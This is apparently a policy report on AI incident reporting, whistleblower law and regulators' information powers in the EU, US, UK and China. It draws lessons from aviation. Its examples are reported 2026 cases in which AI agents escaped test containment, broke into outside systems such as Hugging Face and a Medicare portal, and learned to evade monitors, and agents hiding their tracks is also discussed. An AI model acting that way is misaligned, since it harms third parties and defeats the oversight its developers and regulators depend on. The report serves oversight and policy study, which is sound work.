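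EU law comes closer to covering the event itself. The AI Act's list of serious incidents does not mention cyberattacks, and it is doubtful that the data taken from Hugging Face amounted to "serious harm to property". But OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. Its initial report would have been due by 25 July, and it told the European Commission about the event on 20 or 21 July.

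The EU's rules cover an attack like this one, but lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to a model still under test. California's law applies to unreleased frontier models, but probably doesn't cover this kind of attack. A government relying on either might not receive a report of a similar attack involving an unreleased model.

### How near misses dropped out of the state laws

The attack harmed Hugging Face, but it was only a near miss as a catastrophe. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents, though it notes that there was no agreed definition by July 2025. Most of California's definition requires actual harm, which was the legislature's choice. An analysis for the California State Assembly in September 2025 records amendments that limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that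 result in harm.

New York's legislature originally went further. Its 2025 bill required a report within 72 hours of an incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* explains. That wording would very likely have covered the Hugging Face attack. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* noted at the time that California, by contrast, had confined its rule on hacked models to cases of physical harm.

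The governor then reportedly threatened to veto the New York bill or replace it with California's text. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the compromise kept several of the original provisions but replaced much of the rest. It dropped the broader incident definition. Companies now have a single definition to follow in both states, and it doesn't require them to report most near misses.

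If developers have to report only actual harm, the government can learn about escapes late. Suppose a developer's monitoring detects nine out of ten escapes by its agents, and one escape in 1,000 causes enough harm to meet the legal definition of a reportable incident. The government would typically receive no reports until about 1,000 escapes had happened. If the developer also had to report near misses, the government would have received about 900 reports by then.

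### How many reports have arrived

No regulator appears to have published a count of the AI incident reports it has received. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised yearly totals from January 2027, and New York's office must do so from January 2028. The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI notified it about the Hugging Face attack and the German wiki, and that Anthropic notified it about break-ins by Anthropic's models.

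California's first total may be hard to interpret. If it is zero, developers may have had no qualifying incidents, the definition may have excluded worrying incidents, or companies may have broken the law by not reporting. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The office could make the total more useful by also publishing the number of reports it judged not to qualify. Members of the public can also file reports, so a victim such as Hugging Face could send one, although the office does not have to review it.

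### Proposals to widen the duty

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that incidents are reported, investigated or used to improve safety. GovAI, a research organisation, makes seven recommendations, and the incidents of 2026 suggest what each could achieve:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses. This would remove the argument over whether an attack with limited damage counts.
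2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Most of the 2026 break-ins happened at these stages.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI chose which days the outside investigators could examine, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents, so that victims can find out whose agent broke in. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion four days before OpenAI told it who was probably responsible.
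5. Specify what data developers must preserve. Anthropic could search 141,006 old test runs only because it had kept the records.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two recommendations matter most for catastrophic risk, because the others do little good if the government never hears of the event. GovAI adds that the EU's rules led to a notice about Hugging Face but do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers.

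The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already privately exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But how they use it is unclear, and an agent that deceives its own developer doesn't fit easily into those categories.

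OpenAI asked California in August to widen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its request that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" would bring in near misses, and the duty to monitor would prevent companies from avoiding reports by not looking for incidents. But because the proposal concerns third parties' confidential information, it would cover the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach but probably not the German wiki, where the warning sign was that agents were learning to evade their monitors.

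California does not appear to have changed its incident definition since. The two laws that Newsom signed in September concern auditors and evaluators. At a hearing in October, legislators questioned company executives and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

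### What aviation does with near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the job of collecting reports passed to NASA, which had expertise in aviation and no power to punish anyone.

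Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may telephone the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, stamped to prove the filing date, and remove identifying details before the account enters a public database. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it.

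People who file reports also get some protection from punishment. The FAA may not use the reports in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation but will waive the penalty, provided the mistake was inadvertent, the person filed within ten days and they had no recent violations. This gives pilots a personal incentive to report their mistakes candidly.

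Aviation workers have filed more than two million reports with NASA's voluntary reporting system. The reports are good evidence that a hazard exists, such as a confusing chart or two runways that pilots mix up, but poor evidence of how common it is, because the people who choose to report are not a random sample. NASA warns that the counts give only a lower limit. The system supplements compulsory rules, under which operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, and the board investigates independently.

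According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms from AI, aviation owes much of its safety record to the systematic study of past accidents and incidents, though AI differs in important respects. One difference is that AI has far fewer possible reporters. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but readers would recognise OpenAI in an account of 1,200 agents sharing a message board even if its name were removed. A safe harbour for reporting AI incidents would therefore have to rely more on legal protection than on anonymity.

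A pilot also usually knows about a near miss, whereas an AI developer may not. OpenAI seems to have taken up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and if an agent successfully hides its tracks, no one will report the incident. Lessons from AI incidents may also become outdated sooner, because developers replace their models every few months, while aircraft fly for decades. Lessons about the systems around a model should last longer. For example, a finding that on-call staff let a test continue after a warning would still be useful to another company with a completely different model.

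Aviation offers better lessons in getting people to report candidly than in finding every danger. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on other sectors to propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. That combination suits frontier AI well. A law could compel companies to report serious events and near misses, while engineers could send smaller or uncertain observations to a body with no power to punish.

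### Overload, legal exposure and leaks

A broad duty could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that reporting rules can be too broad to act on as well as too narrow for oversight. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8 per cent of 122 test runs. If every such run had to be reported, the same rate across the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched would have produced about 11,600 reports, although only six of those runs involved break-ins.

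The best approach is to match the reporting duty to the severity of the incident. Developers could report individually, and within days, any case in which an agent entered an outside system, deceived its monitors or got around its containment in a way that could have caused severe harm. They could report the rest as quarterly totals with a sample of the records, which would still show a sudden rise in minor violations. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues discuss how to sort incident reports as another of the early choices for California.

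Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. They have particular reason to in Illinois, where reports go directly to the Attorney General, who alone can sue to enforce the act. In California and New York, reports go first to a different office, which may pass them on. NASA's arrangement, by contrast, is designed to keep reports from being used for enforcement.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours for companies that report, and suggests that developers pay a kind of bond in advance and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. An overly generous safe harbour would let a company escape penalties for reckless conduct by reporting it. A sensible compromise, based on the limits used in aviation, could protect a developer that reports promptly and honestly from regulatory fines for an inadvertent failure, but not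 for deliberate violations or concealment. Victims could still claim compensation.

Incident reports can also contain information that attackers want, such as an unpatched software flaw or a method that agents used to escape. California and New York exempt the reports from their public records laws, and California must restrict reports about internal use to staff who need to know. Neither measure prevents theft, so it is safer for the state to hold less information, as with notices of training runs. Developers could send a brief first report, warn the maker of any vulnerable software directly, and keep the full logs for officials to inspect. The law would then have to forbid developers from deleting those logs, as GovAI recommends.

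## Whistleblower channels

Notices, filed documents and incident reports all reach a government through a company's management, and government testers usually need management's permission to examine a model. All of these channels can therefore fail at once if managers want to hide a danger. Whistleblowing is the one channel that can still work in that case, because an employee needs nobody's approval to contact an authority.

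A whistleblower channel needs three things to work. The law must protect the whistleblower from retaliation, such as dismissal. The recipient must be able to understand the report and act on it. The whistleblower must also be allowed to disclose confidential facts, because confidentiality agreements cover nearly everything important about an unreleased model.

The chance that someone reports a danger depends heavily on how many people can use the channel. Suppose 20 employees know of a danger that their company is concealing, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. If the law protects only four of them and the rest stay quiet, the chance falls to about 19 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation probably overstates the chance of a report, because colleagues tend to fear the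 same employer and their decisions may not be independent.

Whistleblowers can reveal only what somebody inside the company has noticed. In the earlier example of 10,000 models, developers concealed 150 known dangers and missed another 250. If each concealed danger had a 64 per cent chance of being reported, whistleblowers would expose about 96 of them, but none of the 250 that developers missed.

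### Evidence from corporate fraud

The best evidence that employees expose what managers hide comes from research on corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, only 7 per cent.

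Financial rewards greatly increased the share of frauds that employees exposed. In health care, where employees who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers, they brought 41 per cent of the frauds to light, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Among employee whistleblowers whose names became known, 82 per cent lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or saw their responsibilities change significantly.

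The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners instead surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its 2024 survey covered 1,921 cases, most of them at smaller organisations. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the cases, and just over half of those tips came from employees. Employees' tips therefore exposed about 22 per cent of all the cases, close to the economists' 17 per cent. Neither study includes undetected frauds, so neither measures what share of all fraud employees expose.

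### Why dangerous but legal conduct is harder to report

An employee who reports fraud can usually point to a law and a document, such as an invoice for work that nobody did, but an AI engineer may have only a strange test result and a belief that it makes a disaster more likely. Competent colleagues may disagree with the engineer, and no court has ruled on how much risk is too much. The rewards that seem to motivate whistleblowers in health care also have no obvious equivalent, because there is no stolen money to recover.

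*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that US law mostly protects private-sector whistleblowers who report specific kinds of wrongdoing, while many of the gravest AI risks are not yet illegal. It adds that financial whistleblower laws followed disasters such as the collapse of Enron, and that Congress could act on AI before one happens.

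### Who can report what in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) protects some reports of danger even if the developer has broken no law. It bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, and from using a contract to prevent such a report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules.

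A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations but not of dangers that break no law. They could still report that their company had published a false safety claim or failed to report an incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts this as a real gain, because employees can now safely tell the authorities when a company misdescribes its safety work.

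The whistleblower rules cover more models than the duty to report incidents does. They apply to dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer has, including one trained with less than 10^26 operations. A covered employee at OpenAI could therefore have reported a catastrophic danger from the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, whatever its training compute.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share disclosures and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any officer or director the employee has accused. This could help senior people connect scattered concerns, although waiting a quarter would have been too long at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The Institute for Law & AI notes that nothing explicitly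 forbids a company from trying to identify the anonymous employee. An employee also needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected if the company identifies them.

Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, but only the Attorney General can enforce the rest of SB 53, according to National Law Review. If an employee shows that their report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether leaving it in place would frighten other employees. The employee can also recover legal fees.

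These are strong remedies, but the official fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest developer that SB 53 classes as "large", and a hundredth of the maximum fine for the law's other violations.

The choice of who can receive reports is a weaker part of SB 53's design. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the Attorney General needs access to specialist expertise and has no clear mandate to intervene if no law has been broken. It also warns that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks, and that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency.

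### The dispute over the late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and every employee. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, describes how amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited this protection to employees in safety roles. The California State Assembly analysis confirms that legislators removed contractors from the bill. The governor's expert panel had recommended covering contractors and third parties, and the investigation found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways cover contractors.

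Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower text. He told the newspaper that if too many people are protected, more of them may use the protection unfairly against companies, and that developers had legitimate fears for their trade secrets. Another argument for the narrower text, from the Institute for Law & AI, is that people responsible for handling safety incidents are likely to make better-informed reports.

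The trade-secret argument is not very convincing for reports to the Attorney General. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law, and officials must weigh the risk to trade secrets before passing the reports on. An engineer with no protected way to tell the state may talk to a journalist instead, which is much worse for the company's secrets. The worry about unfair or mistaken reports is more convincing, but the law already requires reasonable cause.

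SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger from a "foreseeable and material risk", so nobody has to be hurt first and the prediction does not have to come true. The San Francisco Public Press also overstated one of its criticisms when it wrote that the law protects employees only after someone has suffered harm, or if they accurately predict a catastrophe. It appears to have confused what employees may report with the definition of a "critical safety incident", a term SB 53 uses to define who is covered. Most kinds of critical safety incident do require harm. Senator Wiener was right when he told the newspaper that he thought protection applied before harm as well as after.

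The threshold is still very high, because a danger counts only if it meets SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A danger expected to kill 49 people would not qualify. New York's existing whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which the Institute for Law & AI says can mean significant harm to a single person. It also covers contractors.

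### Four people who might know

The table applies California's rules to four people who work for the same large frontier developer.

| Person | Can report a catastrophic danger if no law is broken | Can report a violation of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator on the staff | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer outside the safety team | Unclear; depends on how courts read "responsible for" | Yes, under the general law |
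| Contractor | No, unless a court treats the person as an employee | No, with the same exception |
| Employee abroad | Only if California law governs the employment contract and the job is a covered one | Only if California law governs the contract |

SB 53 may or may not protect the engineer. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a broad reading might cover anyone who works on information security, because stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident, while a narrow reading might cover only part of the safety team. The contractor's exclusion is probably the most damaging, since developers often hire outsiders to attack their models and run safety tests. SB 53 also doesn't protect staff at independent evaluation companies.

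The difference between reporting a danger and reporting a violation would have mattered in July 2026. Even if the takeover of OpenAI's software store, discovered on 5 July, had been a reportable incident, the company would have had until 20 July to report it, so an employee could not have reported a missed deadline before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Anyone who wanted to warn the Attorney General before the attack would have had to report a danger, with reasonable cause to believe that it was catastrophic. Only covered employees can safely make such a report.

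### Europe, the United Kingdom and China

The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange encrypted messages with officials afterwards. The Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, so for more than eight months people could report a breach without being sure that the directive protected them.

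The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff, shareholders and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It generally overrides confidentiality agreements when the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. Whistleblowers can report to the AI Office, which supervises these models.

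The directive covers only reports about breaches of law, but these may include reports that a developer is ignoring a serious danger, because the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. This is less certain for a model still in testing, to which the Act may not apply. An engineer in San Francisco can report to the AI Office, but the directive takes effect through the laws of EU countries and would probably offer little protection against an American employer in an American court.

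The United Kingdom has no whistleblower law specific to AI, but the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who make a disclosure if they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered and that the disclosure is in the public interest. They do not have to identify a broken law or predict 50 deaths, so an engineer at Google DeepMind in London may have better protection than a colleague in California. Contracts cannot remove these rights. The Act makes it easiest to report to the employer or to a regulator on an official list, but AISI, which would understand an AI report best, does not appear to be on that list.

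China has no comparable protection for employees of AI developers. Its Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers network security and requires the authorities to keep their identity confidential. Users can also complain about generative AI services that break the rules. An employee could therefore warn the state, but would have little assurance of keeping their job if the employer found out.

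### The federal bill and Connecticut's law

The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

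People could take these reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no contract could waive their rights or force them into arbitration first. The bill fills most of the gaps in California's law, but it creates no expert body to receive the reports. It also offers no financial reward, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

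In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November. In June he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defence bill at the start of December. If the protections do not pass before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to introduce them again.

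Tam describes Connecticut's law as narrower than those of the other states, with a focus on whistleblower protections and ways to report risks inside the company.

### Protest and new information

Employees of frontier developers have made several well-known public warnings, but few of them gave a government new facts about a model.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, although this put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. The company backed down after press coverage. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that he also publicly alleged that he had seen a violation of internal safety protocols. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which helped to make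 whistleblowing a political issue. The letter objected to confidentiality agreements and weak legal protection and called for better channels, but it did not report a particular danger.

The following month, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. This complaint did go to an authority, but it concerned contracts, and the SEC is not known to have acted on it. William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, described the same agreements to a Senate subcommittee that September.

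Some later cases are harder to interpret. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the uncertainty itself discourages other employees from raising concerns, because retaliation is hard to prove.

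Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 in public protest. He wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that his departure increased the alarm as senators debated new legislation. Politicians can learn from a warning like this how worried insiders are, but it does not identify which model an inspector should examine.

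The unnamed OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the German wiki provided new information, including a claim of pressure from executives that the company was unlikely to volunteer. But SB 53 does not protect disclosures to news agencies. It is not publicly known whether the leak prompted OpenAI's incident report to the European Commission.

No government is publicly known to have acted against a developer because of an employee's report about a dangerous frontier model. Such reports are usually confidential, so some may have had effects that are not public. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about reports from covered employees, but need not include reports that other staff make under the general law.

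## Powers to demand information and open investigations

An employee's tip about a dangerous model is of little use unless the authority that receives it can follow it up, even if the company doesn't want to help. The authority can send the company a formal request for information, usually backed by a penalty for refusing or giving misleading answers.

Developers send notices, filed reports and incident reports without being asked, because a law or code specifies in advance what they must send. When officials request information, they choose what to ask. A developer can lawfully stay silent about an event that no reporting duty covers, but if officials ask about it directly, the developer has to disclose it, refuse to answer or lie, and the law can punish refusing or lying.

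The drawback is that officials need some idea of what to ask. If an official had asked OpenAI in June 2026 how it isolated its test environments, the company could have accurately described the design. The official would have needed a hint that agents were leaving one another messages in a shared software store before asking about it. A broad request, such as one for every case in which an agent got around a restriction, requires much less prior knowledge, but the company can list only the cases it has recognised. A request helps a developer detect more dangers only if it also requires the developer to look for them.

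### From documents to the model itself

The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its powers become more intrusive step by step.

Article 91 covers requests for information. The Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to judge whether a developer complies. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. A developer that ignores the request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. (Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the limit for these offences at 1 per cent, but Article 101 of the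 Act supports the higher figure.)

For the hypothetical company with two billion dollars in yearly revenue, 3 per cent is 60 million dollars, compared with California's maximum of one million per violation. The 15-million-euro alternative exceeds 3 per cent of turnover for companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue could therefore still face a substantial fine in Europe, even though it largely escapes the American state laws.

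The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the answers under Article 91 were insufficient to assess compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before asking for access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

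The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers took effect, allows access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Officials can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and can inspect and change the system's state while they use it. They can also make the developer switch off logging of what they do, which keeps the test questions secret. On paper, this is far more access than the American and British testers can insist on.

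The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any model developer in the previous 12 months. This check is sensible, but it could count against many of the people who know these models best.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. Its members include Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three outsiders who went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The panel can give the Commission warnings that do not depend on the developers' management, but its members still have to learn of a danger first.

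| Power | What officials get | Access to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Documents and written answers | No |
| Structured dialogue (Article 92) | Explanations of tests and safeguards | No |
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | A reason to investigate | No |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Their own test results | Yes, including weights and source code if needed |
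| Measures (Article 93) | No new information; the developer must fix, restrict or withdraw the model | No |

This list of powers over AI models does not include surprise visits, inspections of a company's premises or interviews. Mondaq describes a power under Article 75a to carry out such inspections and interviews, but only for certain AI systems, such as a product that a developer has built on its own model. Interviews would have been valuable at OpenAI, where nobody had put together what different employees knew.

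### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 29 August. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Constantin reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The other set concerned companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Those summaries matter for copyright, but officials can learn almost nothing about catastrophic risk from them.

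Sources differ on how many companies received questions. Mondaq reports that more than 30 received the questions about training data alone. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, put the number at about 20, plus about ten companies that received the safety questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, and that the Commission had enclosed guidance on carrying out an external evaluation.

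Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) relays that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Informal talks are quicker, but a developer risks less by being vague in them, because the fine for misleading answers applies to responses under Article 91. OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. According to Constantin, who cites Euronews, the AI Office found the documents insufficient and turned to formal requests in October.

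The October questions were much better aimed at loss of control. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe all instances in which their models had breached containment, say whether any had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. The scientific panel, which had held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, contributed some of the questions. The request for all instances is important because it obliges the companies to disclose incidents that nobody outside has heard of.

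The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, so opening them would be a step towards a fine but would not give it new ways to get information. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before proceedings open if it has initial evidence of a breach and there is a risk of serious damage. Any case against the two companies would also have to deal with the dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could do this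 by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had filed no report about an incident in May, when the company's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Soares also quotes an analysis by Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who wrote that information requests "are not enough to enforce the AI Act". That seems right when a developer gives incomplete answers, because officials who have only its documents may never notice what is missing.

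### Inquiries in the United States and Australia

American authorities can compel a great deal of information, but no federal authority has powers designed for frontier models.

| Authority | What it can compel | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents, written answers and testimony | Consumer harm and unfair competition |
| Senate committee | Documents and testimony, if it issues a subpoena | Anything Congress could legislate on, including tail risk |
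| State attorneys general | Documents and testimony in an investigation | Mostly consumer harm; catastrophic risk where a state has a frontier AI law |

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC can also order a whole industry to file special reports without suspecting any company of an offence, so it could ask every frontier developer about models escaping from testing. But its main task is to stop unfair or deceptive business practices, such as false claims about a product's safety. An unreleased model that deceives its developer fits that task poorly, because no consumer has bought anything.

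Senators can ask about tail risk directly. Members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman in September, but he faced no penalty for an evasive reply. A committee can issue a subpoena and begin contempt proceedings against anyone who defies it. Individual members can do neither, which may explain why OpenAI, according to Representative Ryan, refused to answer a letter he wrote with a colleague.

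California's Attorney General is better placed to investigate than most state officials, because SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives him a specific breach to look for. He still needs a reason to suspect one. If the Office of Emergency Services decides that an event was not reportable, as it did with the Hugging Face attack, his investigators have less evidence to start from.

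In Australia, a parliamentary hearing took testimony in October, after the Medicare breach had become public. Hearings like this can establish who knew what and when, and the emails that the government tabled in November did so in detail. A parliament is unlikely to discover an unknown incident this way, because it would have no reason to call the hearing.

### Would a demand have uncovered the 2026 incidents?

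No authority is known to have uncovered any of the 2026 incidents by demanding information. This is a harsh test of the EU's powers, because they began only after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their main incidents. A fairer test is to imagine that the EU had held these powers all year.

If the Commission had asked every frontier developer on 1 June to list all cases in which a model had breached containment, and they had taken six weeks to answer, the answers would have reached Brussels around 13 July. In the autumn, replies arrived about six weeks after Euronews reported the requests.

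| Case | What the developer could have answered | Uncovered early? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, 11–13 July | An internal team had seen agents reaching the internet around 26 May | The warning signs, perhaps, but as the attack was ending |
| Anthropic's three break-ins, from April | Nothing, because it had not searched its records | No |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | Nothing, because OpenAI had not found the breach | No |
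| German wiki, spring | The agents' activity, if the staff who reportedly knew had passed it on | Possibly |
| Google's test, May | Depends on when Google found out | Not known |

Demanding that the developers search their records would have worked much better. Anthropic's search took about a day to find its break-ins. If the Commission had ordered the same search in May, it could have learned of the earliest break-ins two months before Anthropic did. Officials would only have had to suspect that supposedly isolated agents might reach real systems, without a tip about a particular victim. Loss of control was already on the EU's list of risks.

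The Commission's requests of 29 August came close to a real test of its power to demand information. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August and notified Australia on 10 September, 12 days after the requests. If the Commission had asked about past escapes and set a ten-day deadline, it could have learned of the breach before the Australian government did. The known topics of the requests don't show whether it asked about past escapes.

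### The case for standing inspection

Inspectors who worked at a developer's offices all year, as some inspectors do at American nuclear plants, would not need to know in advance what to ask. They could read security alerts as they came in, attend the meetings where staff decide whether to resume a test, and choose for themselves which engineers to talk to. Unlike the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, they would work for the government, and the company could not end the arrangement.

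OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to recognise the danger in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. If an inspector had an independent 30 per cent chance (an invented figure) of recognising it each time, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66 per cent. In practice the chances would not be independent, because an inspector who misread the first alert would be more likely to misread the next. Anthropic's break-ins would have been harder to catch, since no alert drew attention to them and an inspector would have had to suggest the search.

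The cost of inspection is small compared with the budgets of the companies involved. Placing two inspectors at each of the ten or so companies that received the EU's safety questions would take about 20 people and cost about four million euros a year, assuming 200,000 euros per inspector. Recruiting enough inspectors would be harder than funding them. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, so adding 20 inspectors would increase the number of safety staff by half.

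The risk to trade secrets is a more serious objection. An inspector would learn about training methods that are valuable to rivals, and might later work for one of them. A law could require inspectors to wait before joining another developer, and to read sensitive files on the premises without taking copies. Inspectors can also grow too friendly with the people they watch, so they should move between companies every year or two.

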